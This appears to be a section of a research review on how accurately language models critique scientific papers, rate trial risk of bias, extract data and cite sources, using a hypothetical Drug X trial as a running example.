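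The gap is partly due to the length of the lists. Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each give around 18 possible pairs, and 21% of those is nearly four matches. Two human reviews give around 80 pairs, and 3% of those is nearly three matches. Two AI reviews therefore had about as many points in common as two human reviews, but those points made up most of a short AI review and only a minority of a human one. The limit of five criticisms probably also increased the overlap, since each model could list only its top concerns.

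Asking three models is better than asking one. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, about the same as another human would, and three together made 46%. But their agreement is weak confirmation, because models tend to make the same points. If all three object to the length of the Drug X trial, the user has something closer to one opinion than to three. Adding a human reviewer would widen the range of criticisms more than adding a fourth model.

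### Recurring weaknesses

The experts also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds of weakness, and five kinds cover nearly three-quarters of those 260 comments.

The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the model misjudged what is normal in a field. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an agricultural study for projecting global losses of species from statistical models whose main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and added that 36% was impressive. The expert was right about the norms of ecology, but someone deciding how far to trust a global projection would still want to know how little of the variation those factors explained.

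Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or out of scope. In a study of how bacterial communities resist invaders, GPT-5.2 objected that the invading species kept arriving throughout the experiment, with no parallel experiment in which it was introduced only once. The expert thought this too harsh because the authors had not claimed that their result was universal.

In 37 comments, experts pointed out that a model had declared something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the methods section described a correction for it, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material, because a model summarises files that exceed what it can hold at once and loses details. Readers can easily catch this kind of error by opening the paper and searching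 for the "missing" item, but they have almost no way to catch it otherwise.

Twenty-eight comments were about repetition across the three models. For a paper on deaths from extreme temperatures during the pandemic, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro quoted the same sentence and made the same objection, that removing covid-19 deaths from the data does not make the remaining deaths independent of the pandemic.

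The last of the five, with 24 comments, was vague or long-winded criticism without a recommendation. For example, a model might write a page about the difficulties of measuring blood pressure without telling the Drug X investigators what to change.

The experts also praised the models, most often for their attention to statistics and for reading the authors' code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they don't do this regularly themselves because it takes so long.

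### Planted errors

Expert ratings cover only what a reviewer wrote. To measure what reviewers miss, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues such as contradictions between sections) and three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one swaps digits, and a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100.

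Each paper received up to 12 errors, spread over three copies so that no copy had more than four. A fourth copy had no added errors, to measure how often the systems raised false alarms. Three AI judges decided whether each review had identified each error.

The systems included plain models, which received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions. They also included Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run scripts and fetch files, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system. Skepthical combines several models and must check calculations with software and read the cited papers. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each system found.

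| System and prompt | Astrophysics, all errors | Machine learning, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7 | 43.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3 | 81.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3 | 72.2 | 20.9 |
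| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3 | 51.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 |

With a one-sentence prompt, which many people would use, results differed by about 50 points depending on the model. The long, detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics looks less impressive beside an extra test, in which GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of those instructions found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors. Two small open models trained on peer reviews or error detection found almost no errors, even in machine learning, their own field.

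Citation errors are the closest to the Drug X problem, because finding them can require comparing a sentence with the document it cites. Claude Code could download papers, but according to its logs, it never downloaded a cited one. Skepthical has to retrieve cited papers, and in astrophysics it found far more citation errors than any other system. It had no such lead in machine learning, where Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned enough of the literature in training to spot many misquotations without looking up the sources. That training would not help with a little-known trial such as the one on Drug X.

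For most systems, the judges found fewer than 10% of complaints about the clean copies to be clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. These rates exclude complaints that the judges could not settle. People checked only the detection results, and only for one paper.

### Figures that contradict the text

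*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used real errors instead of planted ones. In each of 31 manuscripts, a peer reviewer had already found a figure or table that contradicted the text. In one manuscript, the caption listed written input for the third of three setups, but the diagram showed a photograph as the input.

Six models reviewed the full manuscripts without being told that anything was wrong. Of their 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure and 26.4% raised some concern about it, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The 3.3% is probably too high, because it comes from AI graders. When two of the researchers examined 19 of the reviews the graders had accepted, they agreed with the graders on only 10.

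A review's mention of the flawed figure was little evidence that the model had noticed the flaw. In the papers where the researchers could compare the two, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and the nearest unflawed figure 53.6% of the time. A model can therefore discuss a figure fluently without having compared it with anything.

In a second experiment on the same manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues tested which kinds of help improved detection. Without help, the models identified 4.3% of the contradictions. Telling them which figure to look at, without saying that it had an error, raised this to 20.4%. Telling them to look for contradictions, without naming a figure, gave 7.0%, an increase that could easily be chance. Having the models choose the figures most central to the paper and then check the top three gave only 4.8%, partly because the flawed figure was among them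 just 34% of the time.

The six models' results varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses in the first experiment and reached 45% in the second when told which figure to check. The strongest current models may do better, since three of the six tested were small and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 served only as graders.

### Good criticisms and missed errors

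A model can outscore the best human reviewer in one study and overlook a contradiction between a figure and its caption in another, in large part because the researchers counted different things. Suppose a paper has ten flaws and a model describes three of them accurately. The model will get full marks if experts rate its three criticisms, but 30% if researchers count how many of the ten flaws it found.

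In a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, about 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms passed all three tests, but the model made only 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms that had passed them. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best balance between the two measures, and it still missed more than 60% of the human criticisms that passed. The models missed some of these because they were limited to five criticisms. With a limit of 15, GPT-5.4 made 42% of the human criticisms that passed.

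The two kinds of test also cover different flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors with a definite location and answer. They excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments, the sort of problems experts tend to call significant, because these are hard to score. A model can use the abstract and general information about how trials usually work to flag that 12 weeks is too short to see strokes. But it has to compare two particular places among hundreds to detect that the Drug X report gives 212 patients in a table and 221 in the text.

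Models may also have detected some of the errors they seemed to miss but left them out, as a referee might sensibly leave out a typo or a discrepancy in the second decimal place. When the long instructions told the same models to check such details, detection rose in most cases. This suggests that the models could find many errors that they had not looked for or had left out as minor. The results on figures are less easily explained this way, because a real contradiction is worth mentioning and most models missed it even when they were shown where to look.

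A model asked whether a claim holds up may also endorse a doubtful one. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, had AI systems label claims from 300 papers as supported, flawed, questionable or impossible to verify. When GPT-5.5 assessed the claims in a single pass, it labelled as supported 29.6% of those that annotators had marked as flawed or questionable. The figure was 15.3% for Codex, an OpenAI coding program that could gather evidence and run the papers' code, and 6.8% for the researchers' own system. Yue and colleagues also developed the test, so an independent team might find a smaller gap.

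A criticism from a good model is usually worth following up, but a lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the study is sound. The results on figures also suggest that it helps to ask about something specific, such as "Does this report contain a result for strokes?" rather than "What is wrong with this trial?", because the question directs the model to the right place. However, nobody in these studies compared the two kinds of question on trial reports.

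### Missing populations

None of these benchmarks has a score for missing populations. The closest is an older benchmark by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025). They edited papers on language processing to introduce a known limitation, such as too few comparisons with other methods. They then told the models which aspect of the paper to examine and allowed three attempts. GPT-4o found 46% of the limitations and humans found 82%.

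Xu and colleagues' list has 11 types of limitation, and none concerns the people in a study. The nearest are "limited datasets" and "inappropriate datasets", which suit computer science. They also ran a small trial on biomedical papers, in which GPT-4o scored 31%, which works out at 5 of 16 limitations. The model is long out of date and the sample is tiny, so the result is almost no guide to how today's models would appraise a clinical trial. Another benchmark, *BAGELS* (2025), covers limitations in biology papers as well as computer science papers, but cautions that its findings may not carry over to other fields.

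One case in the Nature-family study did involve a missing population. A brain-imaging paper had used gene-activity data from healthy donors to explain brain changes in people with schizophrenia, depression, epilepsy and other conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these illnesses alter gene activity, so the healthy pattern might not apply to patients. The expert agreed that the objection was accurate but called it unconstructive because the authors could not fix the problem. Kim and colleagues classified it as an overly harsh demand.

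That verdict is fair for a review meant to help authors improve a manuscript, but it is a poor guide for readers. A clinician wondering whether the finding applies to patients needs to know that the data came from healthy people, even if no better data exist. Similarly, the Drug X investigators could not add people over 65 after the trial ended, but a doctor with a 78-year-old patient would still want to know that this group was left out. Ratings designed for peer review can therefore penalize useful warnings about applicability.

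These studies also don't test whether models can judge indirectness as GRADE defines it. A list of groups absent from a study would be easy to produce and score, but few of those absences would lower a GRADE rating. A proper test would need to give credit for identifying the absent groups that matter and explaining why they matter. It would also need to include surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure.

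Models can overstate a study's findings themselves, as well as miss overstatement in a paper. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared model-written summaries of research with the original texts. Most of the models they tested stated the findings more broadly than the researchers had, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, a summary might turn "Blood pressure fell in adults aged 40 to 65 without kidney disease" into "Drug X lowers blood pressure". A reader or a second model given only that summary cannot tell that the study excluded anyone.

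### Counter-claims and contradicting studies

To write a counter-claim such as "a larger trial found no effect on strokes", a model needs information about the other trial, either from its training or from a search. None of these studies measures how many of the contradicting studies a model retrieves when given a claim.

Indirect evidence suggests that searching the literature helps models criticise papers. In tests by Xu and colleagues, giving GPT-4o extracts from five related papers raised its score from 46% to 62%. Yue and colleagues report that checking the literature increased the share of known problems their system found by 14.6 percentage points. But both systems looked for papers on similar topics, to learn what is standard in the field or whether an idea was new. Such a search could return ten trials that agree with the Drug X trial and miss the one that doesn't.

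Peer review is also an awkward setting for testing how well models find weaknesses. In nine comments, experts in the Nature-family study complained that a model had cited evidence published after the manuscript, which is unfair to authors who could not have known about it. But someone deciding today whether to take Drug X would especially want that later evidence.

Asking a model for contradictions can lead it to report false ones. In one part of the figures experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the text of each manuscript. A panel of AI graders without access to the answers found that 36% of these reviews claimed some conflict between parts of the paper, but only 2.2% identified the one that the peer reviewers had documented. Some of the other conflicts may have been real, although an audit of reviews from the first experiment found few genuine ones. Telling models to look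 for contradictions also led them to claim more, without clearly helping them find the right one. A user who asks for evidence against the Drug X claim could also get false contradictions, and would have to open the cited studies to check whether they contradict the claim.

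## How accurately models rate risk of bias and extract data

Researchers have also asked models to apply Cochrane's risk-of-bias tools to clinical trials. These ratings are easier to score than free-form criticism, because the model picks from a few categories and researchers can compare its choice with a human reviewer's. With three categories, models have matched the reviewers' overall rating in 36% to 70% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because experienced reviewers often disagree with each other.

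### One rating, step by step

Allocation concealment means that the staff who enrol patients cannot find out which treatment the next patient will get. Concealment is a separate domain in Cochrane's earlier tool, RoB 1, but in RoB 2 it is covered by one of three signalling questions in the domain on randomisation.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial report that explains its randomisation in one sentence: an independent psychologist generated the list with Excel's RAND function. Suppose the report contains nothing else about randomisation and the two groups looked alike at the start.

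| Signalling question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation sequence random? | Yes | RAND produces random numbers |
| Was the sequence concealed until staff had enrolled and assigned the participants? | No information | The sentence covers who made the list, but not who kept it or who could see it |
| Did differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem? | No | The groups looked alike |

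The tool's algorithm turns these answers into "some concerns". If the psychologist had released each assignment by telephone only after a patient had joined, the second answer would be "yes" and the domain would be at low risk. If the list had been posted on the clinic wall, that answer would be "no" and the domain would be at high risk.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that Huang and colleagues tested, found the sentence about Excel but answered "no information" to the first question. This mistake did not affect the rating, because the algorithm treats "yes" and "no information" alike for that question. The same mistake on the second question could change a low-risk rating to "some concerns".

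Human reviewers don't always stick to the text either. One Cochrane review team found no mention of concealment in a trial report but assumed that the experienced investigators had done it properly: "These details were likely omitted for word‐count purposes." A model that takes the report literally will give a different rating, and it is not obvious which rating is right.

### Following the tool's own rules

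A model can answer the signalling questions sensibly and then give a rating that contradicts its answers. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 626 RoB 2 assessments. It examined whether each model skipped questions when RoB 2 required it, whether its rating for each domain followed from its answers, and whether its overall rating followed from the domain ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, did best, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. The figure was 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.8% for GPT-5.1.

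The team calls this a catastrophic compounding of errors, which seems too strong for Gemini. Its ratings followed from its answers at least 87% of the time in four of the five domains, but only 58% of the time for deviations from intended interventions. If errors in different domains are independent, all five domains should be consistent in about 47% of assessments, which is almost exactly what the team found. Without the deviations domain, the figure would be about 81%.

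An easy remedy is to have the model answer the questions and ordinary software apply the algorithm. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet study, this raised agreement with human reviewers from 55% to 95% for one version of the domain on deviations.

The benchmark's second part uses RoB 1 and compares the passage a model cites with the one human experts quoted. In 35.5% of all cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the experts' rating but cited a passage that did not closely match theirs. The team calls these "blind guesses". However, the matching requirement was strict, and a different passage might justify the same rating. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of "blind guesses" fell from 46.5% under the strictest requirement to 3.1% under the loosest. The opposite error is harder to attribute to strict matching. When Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the experts' passage, it still gave the wrong rating 18.6% of the time.

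### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of trials that two raters put in the same category. It is the simplest measure of whether a model's ratings match someone else's, which these consistency tests don't show. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, compared GPT-4o with Cochrane reviewers on 75 trials and found agreement on 38 (50.7%).

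Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Given how often the reviewers and the model used each category, Rose and colleagues calculated that random rating would produce 37.1% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here that is (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22.

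The table shows why kappa falls when most trials get the same rating, even if two raters nearly always agree. It uses two invented sets of 100 trials, with only two possible ratings.

| | Mostly low-risk trials | Evenly split trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both rate the trial low | 84 | 44 |
| Both rate it high | 4 | 44 |
| Reviewer low, model high | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewer high, model low | 6 | 6 |
| Percentage agreement | 88% | 88% |
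| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first set, each rater calls 90% of the trials low-risk, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their agreement can exceed chance by at most 18 percentage points, and their 12 disagreements remove most of that margin.

Some researchers therefore report other measures. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the agreement minus one, is 0.76 for both sets. Gwet's AC2, a version of the AC1 that Kim and colleagues preferred, can give partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. But the low kappa in the first set reflects a real weakness, because the model found only four of the ten trials that the reviewer considered high-risk, compared with 44 of 50 in the second set.

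Percentage agreement can make a model look much more accurate than it is. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet study assessed half of its trials for the effect of adhering to the treatment, and the human reviewers rated all 20 of these high-risk overall. Claude matched them 70% of the time, or 90% when software applied the algorithm, but a program that always answered "high" would have scored 100%.

### Agreement in five recent studies

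*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and covered 200 trials. The others are the study by Rose and colleagues; *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026); *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026); and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026). In the last column, "severe" means that the model tended to rate the risk of bias higher than the humans did.

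| Study | Models | Trials and tool | Reference standard | Agreement | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | 50.7%, kappa 0.22 | Lenient |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100, RoB 1 | Cochrane reviews | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39 | Unclear |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four | 100, RoB 2 | Reviews in leading medical journals | Kappa 0.06 to 0.13 | Severe |
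| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50, RoB 2 | The researchers' own panel | 46%, kappa 0.23 | Severe |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | The same 50, RoB 2 | Authors of the original reviews | 36%, kappa 0.14 | Severe |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5 | 180, RoB 2 | Reviews in an obstetrics journal | 60% to 62%, kappa 0.36 to 0.40 | Unclear |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 79% and 86% in two runs, counting "some concerns" and "high" as one category | Severe |

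All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have superseded them. Differences between rows may come from the choice of trials, the prompt or the tool as well as the model. The best evidence of progress comes from Nagao and Kawakita's study, in which three models rated the same 180 trials. GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers on 60% to 62% of the overall ratings, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

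In the first row, GPT-4o was considerably more lenient than the Cochrane reviewers, who rated 53 of the 75 trials high-risk. The model rated only 28 of those 53 high and rated 12 low. Part of the reason may be that Rose and colleagues gave it only the methods section of each report, and a high dropout rate would usually appear in the results.

Later models were mostly too severe, but a severe model can still miss serious problems. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, o3 rated 17 trials high-risk. The human panel agreed on five of these, had some concerns about ten and rated two low-risk. The panel rated six more trials high-risk, two of which o3 had rated low-risk. A reader who checked only the trials o3 rated high-risk would have checked many that the panel rated lower and missed the six that o3 did not flag.

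Models can also give different ratings when they assess the same trial twice. When Rose and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, GPT-4o gave the same overall rating for 74.7% of the trials. Lai and colleagues found 89% agreement on individual domains between two runs of o3-mini-high. An overall rating that changes in about a quarter of trials is a poor basis for a decision, and even a consistent rating can be wrong.

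Few results have been published for models released in 2026. The consistency benchmark tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its main RoB 2 results measure how well models follow the tool's rules, not how often they agree with reviewers. *Comparing Large Language Models for Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Gonzalez, Miranda Olmedo and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a new comparison, submitted in August, and reports no results.

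Some review teams began using language models to rate risk of bias before this evidence was available. In *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (2026), four AI systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted RoB 2 ratings, which Opus 4.5 then reconciled before human review. The reviewers acknowledge that they did not calculate how well the systems agreed. A later review, *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition* (2026), also used models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but two of its authors made their own ratings before seeing the AI output, which kept the human ratings independent of the models'.

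### When the human reviewers disagree

All of the agreement figures treat some human rating as correct. That assumption seems doubtful, because human reviewers can agree poorly with each other. Sahu cites a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers using RoB 2, and a kappa of 0.02, hardly better than chance, between Cochrane reviewers and outside panels who rated the same physical therapy trials with the earlier tool.

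In Gandhi and colleagues' study, a human panel, the original review authors and the model o3 all rated the same 50 trials. The panel agreed with the original authors on 54% of the overall ratings (kappa 0.36) and with o3 on 46% (kappa 0.23). The two human groups agreed more often than the panel and o3 did, but with 50 trials the difference could be chance. The original authors rated 12% of the trials high-risk, the panel 22% and o3 34%. The model would therefore look worse if judged only against the original authors' ratings than if judged only against the panel's.

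Human reviewers sometimes disagree about how to apply the rules. For example, when patients knew which treatment they got and rated their own pain, but the researcher recording the scores did not know, some Cochrane reviewers treated the measurement as protected from bias because the researcher was blinded. The reviewers Huang and colleagues recruited for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet study treated it as exposed to bias because the patients were judging their own pain. The two groups agreed on only 67.5% of ratings in this domain, and a model could not match both groups on the rest.

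Other disagreements arise because the raters have different documents. Selective reporting is often the models' weakest domain, and Nagao and Kawakita found only 47% to 51% agreement on it, which they suggest is because the models could not consult trial registries. Nyrhi and colleagues likewise found that models failed to retrieve public protocols, even after identifying the registration number. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet study, however, the recruited reviewers used only the main text of each report, as the model did, and agreement on this domain was 93.8%, compared with 73.8% against Cochrane's ratings of the same trials. Much of the apparent weakness may therefore come from missing documents, but the model's rating will still lack that evidence if a user uploads only the published article.

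Missing documents don't fully explain the models' low agreement with human raters. When Nyrhi and colleagues replaced the models' selective reporting ratings with human ones wherever the protocol was unavailable, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the models were too strict.

The reference can also contain mistakes. Lai and colleagues found a typographical error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial, affecting three domains. Correcting it raised o3-mini-high's score on one of these domains in the first run but lowered it in the second, where the model had happened to match the mistake. Some references are also created with a model's help, and if people accept its drafts too readily, a similar model will later score well against the resulting reference. *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts answers to the signalling questions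 and shows supporting passages for a person to review. Its dataset of 521 paediatric trial reports combines manual and model-assisted answers.

Clearer rules can improve agreement between human reviewers. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which kappa for overall RoB 2 ratings rose from −0.15 to 0.42 after reviewers received written instructions for applying the tool. Vidor and colleagues tested ROBUST-RCT, a simpler tool from 2025. Three medical students using it reached a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their answers. Four models from the same period agreed fairly well with the students' consensus, with AC2 values from 0.46 to 0.69. These results justify further tests of simpler tools but don't prove that they work better, because the study covered only nine trials and AC2 values are not comparable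 with the kappas in the table. Reviewers could also agree more and still overlook the same biases.

Lai and colleagues' analysis of 74 disagreements between o3-mini-high and Cochrane may be the most useful evidence for anyone checking a rating. In 55 of them (74%), the model had extracted the same key facts as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion. The other 19 came from differences in the facts. Checking the model's quotations against the trial report would mostly catch factual differences. To catch errors of reasoning, the checker needs to know the risk-of-bias tool well enough to judge the model's conclusions. All of these figures are for models working alone, whereas in the TRoB-1 study clinicians corrected a model's ratings.

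### Extracting data

Data extraction means copying facts from a study into a table, such as the number of participants, their ages, their treatment and their outcomes. It requires less judgement than a rating, but a wrong number can produce a wrong rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes misread how many patients had been randomised and how many had finished. Suppose the Drug X investigators had readings from 360 of the 400 patients they randomised, or 90%. A model that used the 375 who started treatment as the total would calculate 96%, and missing data would no longer look like a problem.

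Three studies report errors by type of item. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, on 30 articles. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit on 20 trials. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) used Nested Knowledge, a review platform, on studies of pancreatic cancer costs. The table shows the percentage of extractions that were wrong, missing, incomplete or in need of a human check.

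| Study and tool | Patient characteristics | Study design or characteristics | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit | 7 | 0 | 27 |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues, GPT-4o | 13 | 3 | 30 |
| Bianchi and colleagues, Elicit | 50 | 0 | 95 |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, Nested Knowledge | 33 | 37 | 16 (use of health care), 34 (costs) |

The rows are not comparable because the teams used different standards. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, most failures were incomplete answers, including all 19 problems with treatment effects. Outright errors affected 10% of the extractions of patient characteristics and 15% of the extractions of treatment descriptions. Helms Andersen and colleagues found invented or mislabelled data in only three or four cases in 90 for each tool, and Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no invented data.

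Readers need patient characteristics to spot a missing population. In two of the studies, the tools extracted these characteristics better than they extracted results. In the third, patient characteristics were below average and were the items most often missing (17.9%), while costs were the most often incorrect (25.4%). Omissions are particularly unhelpful here. If the extracted table gives the Drug X patients' ages but leaves out the exclusion of people with kidney disease, the reader can't see who was missing, even though everything in the table is accurate.

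These scores may also not cover the details that matter most. Bianchi and colleagues asked Elicit for the final sample size and a demographic description, and the answers need not include why people were excluded. At the time, Elicit could not read figures such as flowcharts, where trial reports often show how many people the investigators excluded and why.

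## How often users open the sources behind an AI answer

A reader has to open the study itself to notice what a model's summary has left out. We need evidence of what readers do after they get the answer to know how often they open the study.

### What there is to open

People can open a source only if the answer leads to one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had opted in. In 368,644 of them, the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it.

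The assistant appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of these answers, but it gave a web address in only 1.33%. A claim such as "Studies show that Drug X prevents strokes" would count towards the 31.9% even if the answer named no study. Software detected these phrases, and a small audit suggested that about a third of its detections were wrong. Even after a correction for that, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

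The 1.33% probably understates what users could open, because the collections did not preserve everything on the screen. In these records, only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, contained a web address. But *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited 1,140 answers to mental-health questions and found citations in 379 of the 380 from Perplexity. It also found them in 353 of 380 from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and in 325 of 380 from ChatGPT. The median answer in English had 10 to 12 citations, depending on the product.

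Products that search the web usually give the user sources to open, but less reliably for some questions than for others. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 (9.4%) cited nothing. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were more likely to get an answer without citations, so citations were missing more often where a patient would most need them. For news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models gave at least one web address in 84.7% to 98.3% of answers, but the models had been prompted to cite their sources.

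### What the citations lead to

A link helps readers check an answer only if it works and leads to a relevant document. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten web-search models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions covered 28 subjects, including medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini check 761,495 citations for three types of failure.

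| Failure | Share of citations | What it could look like for Drug X |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence distorts the page it cites | 30.6% | The assistant cites the blood-pressure trial for a claim about strokes |
| The type of source is not credible enough for the subject | 27.1% | The assistant cites a personal blog for the drug's effects |
| The page's purpose conflicts with what the user wants | 5.1% | The assistant answers a factual question with a promotional page |

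When a citation was distorted, the cited page usually did not contain the claim at all. Subtler changes, such as dropping "aged 40 to 65" from a finding, were less common. The models distorted between 12.3% and 44.9% of their citations. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate but drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable types of source. GPT-5 drew only 8.0% from such sources but distorted 42.3% of its citations. A list of respectable-looking references is therefore little assurance that the documents support the answer.

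Most answers have several citations, which raises the chance that at least one fails. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers contained at least one citation that failed in some way. These are shares of answers, although Seo and colleagues present them as the share of users exposed to misleading citations, and a single blog post in the reference list is enough for an answer to count. A poor citation doesn't make the answer wrong. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, although Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

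Between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that no longer existed or that nobody could reach. One linked to a US national climate assessment on a government site that had shut down months earlier. The assessment was an excellent source, but the user could not have checked it at that address.

The judge model agreed well with human annotators on samples of the ratings (kappa between 0.79 and 0.88). A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers could download the pages behind only 63.2% of the citations, because many sites, especially forums, block automated downloads. They therefore consider their failure rates minimum figures. That is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums would often count as unsuitable. It is less clear for the distortion rate, because the missing pages might support the models' sentences as often as the downloaded ones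 do, and an incomplete download can make a sound citation look distorted.

Even so, someone who opened these citations and compared them with the answers would have found many problems. The audit involved no users, so it can't show whether people do this.

### Questioning an answer in the chat

Users can also question an answer without leaving the conversation. In Biswas and Lin's data, they did so in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. This figure combines what the researchers call "checking", such as asking "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", with "challenging", which means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.

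In this study, "checking" means asking the assistant that made the claim, not comparing the claim with its source. The records don't include clicks on sources. A user who opened the report, found it satisfactory and moved on to another subject would count as having accepted the answer. If the user instead found no stroke results and abandoned the conversation, the answer would be left out, because the study covers only answers that got a reply. The 28.7% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of answers whose sources people opened.

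A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

Users were more likely to question answers that included a web address. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 1.7 times as likely to check it and 1.9 times as likely to challenge it as when there was no web address. The link may not have caused this, since people who are already sceptical may ask for links, and disputed subjects may attract both links and objections.

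For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used a model to look for signs of critical behaviour by users in 9,830 multi-turn Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code, than when it did not. The share in which they questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower, and the share in which they pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower.

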